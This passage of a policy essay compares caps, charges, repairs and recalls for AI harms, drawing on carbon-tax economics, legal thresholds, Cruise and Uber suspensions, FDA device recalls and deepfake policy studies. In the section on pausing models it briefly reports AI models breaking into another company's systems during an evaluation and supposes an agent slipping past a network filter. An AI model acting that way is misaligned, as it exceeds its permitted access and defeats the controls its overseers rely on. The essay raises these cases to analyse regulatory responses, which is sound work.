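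Despite this, both pairs of economists favoured a tax for carbon dioxide, which stays in the air for many decades. Newell and Pizer calculated that over ten years a tax would bring nearly five times the expected benefit of a cap. In their data, the stock people had added to the atmosphere was 34 times a year's emissions, so one year's emissions hardly changed the damage from the next tonne, which made b tiny. For a 40-year policy, b would have had to be 360 times as large to make the two methods equally good.

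This conclusion about carbon is now less secure. In *Taxes Versus Quantities Reassessed*, Karp and Traeger (2018) point out that an invention that makes cutting emissions cheaper today will also reduce emissions for years. The future stock will be smaller, so a tonne emitted today does less damage than the regulator expected. Under a tax, companies respond to the lower cost by cutting more than is worthwhile. With plausible parameter values, especially if the invention spreads slowly, a cap can be better even for carbon dioxide.

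### What applies to AI

Persistence should also affect the choice between a charge and a cap for AI harms. If programmers fix a type of defect within days, there is little reason to cap the number of defects, and charging for the harm may work better. The case for a cap is strongest for model weights that nobody can delete. Thresholds can also justify a cap. If the financial system can cope when five banks lose their AI on the same day but not when 80 do, a regulator should limit how many banks depend on one provider, since a fee for dependence might leave the number too high.

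The main reason for preferring a carbon tax does not apply here, because stocks of AI systems and defects are young and small compared with yearly additions. Newell and Pizer warn that their general preference for prices may not hold if the stock is less than twenty times the yearly flow. In the survey of AI-written code by Liu and colleagues, AI assistants added about 443,000 of the issues that the researchers could follow within the last nine months. Only about 105,000 issues of any age remained. A year of rapid growth can therefore multiply the stock, and with it the damage from each further addition. This removes the presumption in favour of a price, but it doesn't prove that a cap is better for code, since many of these defects also disappear quickly.

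Weitzman also shows that a cap on quantity becomes more attractive if reductions tend to be most expensive when they are most valuable. This seems likely for AI agents. When an agent becomes much more capable, its users lose more by giving it up, and it can also do more damage. A company that pays a fixed charge per action would respond by using the agent more.

How quickly a regulator can revise a policy also matters. In Hoel and Karp's carbon example, a regulator should prefer a tax to a quota until the damage slope reaches a certain steepness. That threshold is about 13 times as high for a regulator who can revise the tax every year as for one who must fix the whole path of taxes in advance. AI use can triple in a year, and legislatures often need longer than that to amend a law.

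Copies of a model's weights differ from pollution mainly in that they multiply, because anyone who has a copy can make another. The stock equation therefore needs the same extra term, g, as for defects that coding agents copy. If each month 95 per cent of copies survive and one new copy is made for every ten, k + g is 1.05. A thousand copies then become about 3,200 in two years, even if the developer releases nothing more. When k + g is above 1, limiting a(t) cannot keep the stock below a ceiling for long.

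Economists have compared taxes and quotas for fishing, where the stock also reproduces. Jensen and Vestergaard (2003) report a later finding by Weitzman that taxes are better when the regulator is unsure how many young fish the stock will produce, because a tax can ensure that the desired number escape capture. This finding is of little help with dangerous models, because the aim is to keep their stock small rather than preserve it, and there is no industry catching stray copies for a regulator to tax.

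A budget for copies that can't be withdrawn has to count releases rather than copies, because developers control only the releases. It also has to account for differences between releases. The first open-weight model with a dangerous ability makes that ability available to everyone, while a second model with the same ability may add little. If the ability is dangerous enough, the budget has to rule out even the first release.

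AI systems also differ in how dangerous they are, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it. If a bank retires 100 agents that look up exchange rates and installs 100 that can make payments, a ceiling on the number of agents is unaffected. One solution is to weight each type by its danger:

S = w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + …

where n is the number of systems of each type and w is the weight. If the lookup agents have a weight of 1 and the payment agents a weight of 50, the bank's stock rises from 100 to 5,000. Climate policy does something similar when it converts methane into an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide. But those conversion factors come from physics, and there is no comparable basis for AI weights. Separate ceilings for a few clearly defined types, such as agents that can spend money without approval, would be cruder but easier to defend.

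Unlike carbon dioxide, which warms the planet without further human action, stored model weights do no harm until someone runs them. A limit on the number of copies therefore cannot replace a limit on the harm from their use.

### What legal thresholds measure

Existing laws contain several numerical thresholds that apply to AI or to large online services. They decide which companies have extra duties, so they are triggers and not targets, and none of them sets an acceptable level of harm:

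| Law | Threshold | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model | An input to the model |
| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | 10,000 registered business users in the EU; the number of registered end-users also counts, with no fixed level | Reach, as a stock of accounts |
| EU Digital Services Act | 45 million monthly users in the EU, on average | Active users over a period |
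| Illinois Senate Bill 315 | Developer revenue | Size of the company |

Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, measures neither use nor stock. It is the same whether the model has no users or a billion, and whether there is one copy or a million. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ calculations is above the 10²⁵ threshold even if it sits on an offline disk, while a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ is below it even if it has 500 million users. The European Commission can still designate the second model using the criteria in Annex XIII, which also include the model's capabilities.

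The compute threshold can help regulators decide which models to examine before release, when developers know the compute figure but there are no users to count. Regulators can't use it to determine whether the risk is growing after release.

Of the two European user counts, the number of registered accounts is a stock, and it can include people who stopped using the service years ago. The number of monthly active users falls when people stop using the service, even if they keep their accounts. Neither count measures how much each person uses the service. The Digital Services Act threshold is for online platforms and search engines, so it covers an AI service only if the service qualifies as one of these.

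Revenue is further removed from risk, since it also changes with prices and leaves out open-weight models that people use for free.

The EU AI Act requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after release, but Mengesha and colleagues note that it specifies no method for analysing the data. A provider could presumably comply without calculating a harm rate or the size of a stock.

### How targets fail

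Any threshold gives companies a reason to stay on the side that benefits them. Ziosi and colleagues warn that companies may exploit a classification scheme's definitions to reduce their obligations. Targets can also be misleading even when everyone is honest.

A company can lower a rate by adding harmless use to the denominator, as with the hospital software that updated its scores more often. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 dangerous answers in 10 million medical conversations. If the company builds it into a phone keyboard, where people use it 90 million times to write birthday greetings, the rate across all conversations falls by 90%, but there are still 1,000 dangerous answers. The company can avoid this distortion by counting only conversations in which the harm could occur, here the medical ones, and fixing that definition before anyone measures the rate. Limiting total harm as well as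 the rate gives further protection, because harmless use can't reduce the total.

A limit on reported harm penalises companies that look for it more carefully. Suppose the limit is 30, and a company causes 100 harms but records only 20. The next year it causes 80 but records 48, or 60 per cent, and breaches the limit. To avoid this, auditors can search a random sample of cases themselves and check what share of the harms they find were already in the company's records. If that share is 60 per cent, dividing 48 by 0.6 gives an estimate of 80 harms. The limit should apply to this estimate, so that a company gains nothing by recording less.

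An average can hide a group at high risk, as in the hospital example. For chatbots, that group may be teenagers, who Mengesha and colleagues say are involved in most of the prominent suicide cases. Here is a hypothetical service with a million users and a limit of 2 harms per 10,000 users:

| | Users | Harms per 10,000, year 1 | Harms per 10,000, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 950,000 | 1 | 0.6 |
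| Teenagers | 50,000 | 20 | 27 |
| Everyone | 1,000,000 | 1.95 | 1.92 |

The service meets its target in both years and improves slightly overall, even though the rate among teenagers rises by about a third. Setting a separate limit for each group likely to be at higher risk would address this problem.

Separate limits are less reliable for small groups, because they have few incidents and chance has more effect on their totals. If a group suffers five harms a year on average and the limit is seven, it will exceed the limit by chance in about 13 per cent of years. If the true average doubles to ten, the group still has a 22 per cent chance of staying within the limit the next year. For rare harms, it is better to set two limits. Exceeding the lower one prompts an investigation, while exceeding the higher one, or repeatedly exceeding the lower one, triggers stronger action.

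Targets can also drift if their baseline moves. Ziosi and colleagues describe how AI developers judge the additional risk of a new model against baselines such as their own previous model or a competitor's. If a target allows each version to be 10 per cent riskier than the last, ten updates can raise the risk to 2.6 times its original level while meeting the target every time. A baseline fixed at a stated date prevents this, but only a limit on the combined total can prevent many companies from each adding a small, acceptable risk.

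A ceiling on the number of systems has a similar loophole. A company with ten agents, each with access to one database, can merge them into a single agent with access to all ten. The count falls by nine, but a single mistake or break-in can now affect every database. Counting permissions as well as agents would close this loophole.

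## Choosing between limits on use, repair and recall

When a harm exceeds its target and the data are reliable, Mengesha and colleagues suggest choosing a response based on why the harm has grown. They favour controlling deployment or access if the main reason is greater exposure, and working on whatever causes the harm if the main reason is that each use does more harm.

An analyst can compare the two contributions by taking logarithms:

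ln(growth in harm) = ln(growth in exposure) + ln(growth in the harm rate)

If use doubles and the harm rate rises by half, total harm triples. In natural logarithms, the growth in use accounts for 0.69 of the total increase of 1.10, or 63 per cent, so the rule supports a limit on use.

The factor that made harm grow is a reasonable starting point, but it isn't always the best one to change. In the researchers' estimates for chatbots and self-harm, all of the growth came from exposure, while the fall in the share of harmful responses prevented about 3.2 million such responses in 2025. To get the same result by limiting use, companies would have had to turn away more than 5 million of the year's 12 million conversations, some probably with people who had no other support.

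CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also warns against relying on one kind of response. It used entries in the AI Incident Database to identify six mechanisms of harm, and argues that measures aimed only at models could miss harm caused by poor integration or failures of human oversight.

### Adding stocks to the rule

The rule covers use and the harm rate, but not what use leaves behind. The forecasting formula given earlier includes both:

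harm = u × E + v × S

Limiting use lowers E, and repairing the cause lowers u, the harm per unit of use. Slower additions, patches, retirement and recall reduce S, the stock of defects or copies, or at least slow its growth. If nobody can reduce the stock, protecting the people at risk may still lower v, the harm that each item does.

| Signal | Likely cause | Response | Indicator of success |
|---|---|---|---|
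| Total harm grows in step with use | More use | Limit use or access, if the harm outweighs the benefit | Total harm, including harm from whatever people use instead |
| Harm per use rises | A new fault, or riskier users or tasks | Repair the cause, with a pause if the harm is severe | Harm per use after service resumes |
| Reports rise, but audits find no more harm | Better reporting | Leave use alone | Share of audited harms already on record |
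| Open defects pile up | Additions outpace repairs | Slow additions or speed up patches | Defects added and fixed each month |
| Old systems run without maintenance | Nobody is responsible for them | Retire them | Number still running |
| A known defect remains in many installed systems | Owners haven't applied the fix | Recall | Share of affected systems fixed, by time since the recall began |
| Dangerous copies circulate outside anyone's control | Open release or a leak | Protect the people at risk | Victims per 100,000 people |

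The last column matters because some responses improve certain figures automatically. Limiting use nearly always reduces the harm from a system, so the reduction is not evidence that the system has become safer.

Companies often combine responses. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) describes how the video company Synthesia reacted to a defamatory incident by restricting content creation to verified business users and banning topics such as politics and race. Microsoft tried to repair its chatbot Tay, but it kept producing offensive content, so the company shut it down permanently.

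*AI Debris* (2026) argues that biased decisions and dependent workflows can persist after an organisation removes a system, and proposes a protocol that requires evidence for each step of a withdrawal. For example, a bank that switches off a faulty credit model still has customers whom the model wrongly refused. The number of past refusals the bank has reviewed would show its progress better than the shutdown date.

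### Suspending self-driving cars

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The next day Uber suspended all its self-driving tests, in the Phoenix area, Pittsburgh, San Francisco and Toronto (Fonseca, 2018, *Uber suspends self-driving car tests after first fatal pedestrian crash*). Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh nine months later (Sherman, 2018, *Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Are Back on the Road for Further Testing*).

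Associated Press' *Uber resumes autonomous vehicle tests in Pittsburgh* (2018) reports that the cars returned with two human backup drivers each and drove only in daylight on weekdays, in good weather, and in an area where most roads had a speed limit of 25 miles per hour. Uber had also switched on the automatic emergency braking built into its Volvos. The return therefore combined a limit on use with a repair. If crashes per mile had fallen, nobody could have told how much of the drop came from the braking system and how much from the limits on where and when the cars drove.

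A suspension gives investigators time, though not always enough. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates such crashes, issued its report on 19 November 2019 (NTSB letter, 2019), eleven months after Uber returned to the road.

In August 2023, after a Cruise robotaxi struck a fire engine, the California DMV cut the number of driverless cars it allowed the company in San Francisco from 300 to 150, according to NACS's *Cruise Self-Driving Cars Suspended in San Francisco* (2023). Limiting the number of cars in use could reduce the expected number of crashes, but each remaining car was as dangerous as before, and on 2 October a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in another crash.

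On 24 October 2023, the California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The department said in its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) that the vehicles were unsafe, that testing posed an unreasonable risk, and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. None of these grounds concerns growth in exposure. A regulator who can't trust a company's information doesn't know whether the harm rate has risen, and stopping use is one of the few measures that works without that knowledge.

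Cruise's collisions then nearly disappeared from the state's records, but only because most of the driving had stopped. The suspension worked as a limit on use, but the drop in collisions doesn't show whether the cars had become safer per mile, so the repair needed a separate test.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes a software fault that made its cars pull over after certain collisions when they should have stayed where they were. The recall covered 950 copies of the software, and the remedy was an update. Cruise or its parent company, General Motors, owned every car, so there were no customers to trace. Cruise had already updated its supervised test fleet and promised to update the driverless cars before they returned to service.

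Cruise estimated that the fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 to 100 million miles. Even at the higher rate, a fleet with the fault would still have a 5 per cent chance of no such collision after about 30 million miles, and at the lower rate, after about 300 million. All test driving in California totalled 23.4 million miles over the four years to November 2024. Crash records therefore could not have confirmed the repair within a reasonable time.

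Cruise reported that, with the update, the car would have remained stationary in the October crash. That test is necessary, but it covers only one crash. Independent testers could run thousands of variations, with the pedestrian in different positions, to check whether the fix works more generally.

### Pausing an AI model

AI developers can also limit use without repairing or removing anything. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another AI company's systems during a security evaluation that Matias and Zhang say lacked sufficient safeguards. After an incident like this, a developer could pause its models' tool use, stop training new models for a time or cancel a planned release.

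A pause in tool use lowers deployment intensity, a pause in training slows the arrival of new models, and a cancelled release keeps a model out of the installed base. None of these measures requires the company to delete weights. If the tendency to break out of restrictions lies in the weights, it will still be there when use resumes.

Suppose a company pauses training for two weeks, and a month after the restart an agent gets past a network filter. This would suggest that the company hadn't dealt with every cause, although closer monitoring might have caught something that would previously have gone unnoticed. To judge a pause, outsiders would need the number of agent actions before, during and after it, and the rate of attempted break-outs in tests before the restart.

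### Recalls of medical devices

Medical devices have a longer record of recalls. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists the AI-enabled devices it has authorised, and researchers have matched this list to the agency's recall database. In the United States, a recall can be either a removal or a correction, such as a software update.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that manufacturers had issued 182 recalls covering 60 of 950 devices, or 6.3 per cent, by November 2024. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counted 43 recalled devices out of 903. Both studies used largely the same list of devices, so their similar rates do not independently confirm each other.

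The recalls often took a long time to finish. When Lee and colleagues ended their study, 108 of the 182 were still open, 20 of them after more than three years. But an open recall counts the same whether hospitals have fixed 99 per cent of the devices or none. Regulators would learn more from the share of devices fixed after one month, six months and a year.

Ren and colleagues found that manufacturers had formally withdrawn few devices from the market. Most recalls of AI devices therefore seem to be repairs, and the number of recalls is a poor guide to how much the number of devices in use has fallen. Lee and colleagues' count of recalls also misses some repairs, because they could not include software updates that manufacturers didn't label as recalls.

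The right repair depends on the cause. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* attributes 85 of 113 recalls to software issues, such as scans that went missing or were sent to the wrong patient. An update can fix these. Ren and colleagues looked at safety reports about each device and found that the most common problems among recalled devices involved how people used them, affecting 12 of the 43. If a hospital uses a device on patients it wasn't designed for, training or a limit on where doctors may use it would probably help more than a patch.

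Ren and colleagues found no safety reports for 22 of the 43 recalled devices in either the American database of adverse events or a collection of notices from 18 European countries. Some reports may exist under other product names, but a monitor that relied on these sources would have had no warning for roughly half of the recalled devices.

None of these studies compares injuries before and after a recall, so they can't show how much harm recalls prevent. Researchers could compare injuries per use between hospitals that had installed a fix and hospitals still waiting for it.

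Lee and colleagues also propose clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirmatory data. This would make removal the default for new devices, whereas a recall happens only after someone discovers a problem.

### Recall powers in the EU AI Act

Article 3 of the EU AI Act distinguishes withdrawal from recall. Withdrawal means preventing an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market, which stops additions to the number of systems in use. Recall means getting a system back from its users, taking it out of service or disabling it, which reduces that number.

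Article 79 lets national authorities require either measure for a system that presents a risk. Article 93 lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. These powers are too new to have much of a track record.

Recall orders should work best for models that run only on the provider's computers, because the provider can switch off access for everyone at once. A provider can withdraw an open-weight model by no longer offering it for download, but it can't disable copies on other people's machines, so a recall order would be largely unenforceable.

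### Did any policy reduce deepfakes?

Abraham and colleagues tried to measure the effect of 22 laws, platform policies and other initiatives on deepfake incidents. For each event, they compared average excess risk, their measure of observed against expected incidents, in the three months before and the three months after. These are some of the results:

| Event | Date | Change, in standard deviations | Adjusted p-value |
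|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's deepfake detection challenge | December 2019 | +1.77 | 0.006 |
| California's deepfake laws take effect | January 2020 | +1.09 | 0.146 |
| TikTok's policy update | August 2020 | −1.78 | 0.002 |
| Bletchley Declaration on AI safety | November 2023 | +0.44 | 0.288 |
| EU AI Act enters into force | August 2024 | +0.29 | 0.068 |

Abraham and colleagues conclude that early action by platforms reduced risk and that later laws and international agreements had no clear effect. But by the same test, TikTok's action caused a large improvement and Facebook's challenge caused an almost equally large deterioration. Facebook's challenge was a competition to build deepfake detectors, so it is hard to see how it could have caused so many more deepfakes. Abraham and colleagues suggest that it may have led people to discover more of them.

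Chance is a more likely explanation for both changes. The database has only 0.2 to 0.3 deepfake incidents a month for this period. At that rate, 41 to 55 per cent of three-month windows would contain no incidents, so one incident more or less could produce a large swing. The algorithm that Abraham and colleagues used to find breaks also puts the start of the quiet period in July 2020, a month before TikTok's policy.

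The small p-values don't rule out chance, because the test treats months as independent when each tends to resemble the one before it. If the correlation between neighbouring months is 0.6 and fades at a steady rate, the average of three months is only about as reliable as the average of one and a half independent months. Abraham and colleagues adjusted the p-values for the number of tests, but that doesn't correct for this correlation.

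A trend causes a further error. If risk rises by 0.1 standard deviations every month for unrelated reasons, the three months after any event will average 0.3 higher than the three months before. With six-month windows, the difference is 0.6. Abraham and colleagues used six-month windows for groups of policies and found significant increases of 1.00 and 1.12 after the January 2020 and January 2022 groups. They reasonably attribute the increases to an existing upward trend, but they should be equally cautious about the decrease after TikTok's policy.

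Timing also makes before-and-after comparisons unreliable. Companies and governments often act after an unusually bad period, and a quieter one would normally follow even if they did nothing. Events can also overlap. The list includes an American executive order and a G7 code of conduct, both from 30 October 2023, and the Bletchley Declaration from two days later, so their before-and-after windows are nearly identical.

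The lack of a clear effect from later laws is weak evidence that laws don't work. The Bletchley Declaration was a non-binding statement by governments, and none of the EU AI Act's duties applied when the Act entered into force.

Using existing data, researchers could run the same test on every month in the series, including months without any policy, and count how often a change of 1.78 appears. If it appears often, the result for TikTok means little.

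Estimating a policy's effect requires a comparison group. Suppose deepfakes on TikTok fell from 40 to 20 after its new policy, while those on similar platforms without a new policy fell from 40 to 30. TikTok's number would probably have fallen to 30 anyway, so the policy's effect would be a reduction from 30 to 20, or about a third. Mengesha and colleagues warn that incident data rarely match the period of a policy closely enough for such an evaluation, though platforms' own removal records might.

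### The dispute over open-weight models

Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so some people oppose releasing the most capable ones. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) notes that a developer who publishes weights can't decommission the systems that others build with them. The same is true after a leak, so keeping weights private reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

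The evidence that copied tools can't be recalled is strong, since it follows from how copying works. How much harm this causes is less certain. Abraham and colleagues point out that people had copied deepfake tools thousands of times before any regulator could act, and that risk then stayed high. But their measure of risk is too uncertain to show that it stayed high because the tools couldn't be recalled. They suggest acting through companies that many users depend on, such as cloud providers and hosting platforms. This wouldn't delete existing copies, but it could slow the spread of new ones and make large-scale use harder.

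Supporters of open release reply that what matters is marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. If scammers defraud 10,000 people a year with existing tools and would defraud 10,200 with a new model, the release adds 200 victims a year. Researchers could estimate this in experiments by giving some participants the new model and others only existing tools. Records of which tool each real attacker used would also help.

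The University of Toronto's computer worm supports both sides. It ran on models that were already public, so releasing another model of similar ability would add little to that danger. But the developers had released those models before anyone had shown that they could run such a worm. An estimate of marginal risk covers only the uses people have thought of by the release date, and copies of the model remain available after new uses are discovered.

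Open-weight models also help defenders, who can run them on private data and search their own software for security holes. Whether this outweighs the help to attackers depends largely on how quickly defenders repair what they find. The evidence on repair is not very encouraging. More than a fifth of the issues that AI assistants introduced into public code were still there when Liu and colleagues checked, and many medical device recalls stay open for years. A more direct measure would compare how long it takes, once a security hole is discovered, to fix most affected machines with how long attackers need to exploit it.

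The other main argument for release is that more people can examine the model. Matias and Zhang provide some support for outside scrutiny, reporting that after OpenAI's incident in the summer of 2026, AI developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. However, independent auditors could examine a model without the developer publishing its weights. Scrutiny of an open-weight model is also less useful if people running old copies never install the corrected version, whereas the provider of a hosted model can correct it for every user at once.

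As a compromise, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile* recommends releasing a model in stages or giving access through a service the developer controls. The developer can then still withdraw the model while the first faults come to light. Recalls of medical devices suggest that this could catch many problems, since 43 per cent of those that Lee and colleagues studied began within a year of clearance. That share is probably somewhat too high, because the newest devices had not been on the market long enough to have late recalls. A year's delay would also hinder researchers and companies that need their own copy of the model.

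For dangerous models already in circulation, the remaining option is to protect potential victims. Banks can delay large transfers and call customers back on a known number, which works against a cloned voice whichever model produced it. Software companies can close the security holes that a worm would use to spread. Tracking victims per 100,000 people would show whether losses are falling, and comparing banks that introduced delays at different times would help establish whether the delays were responsible.
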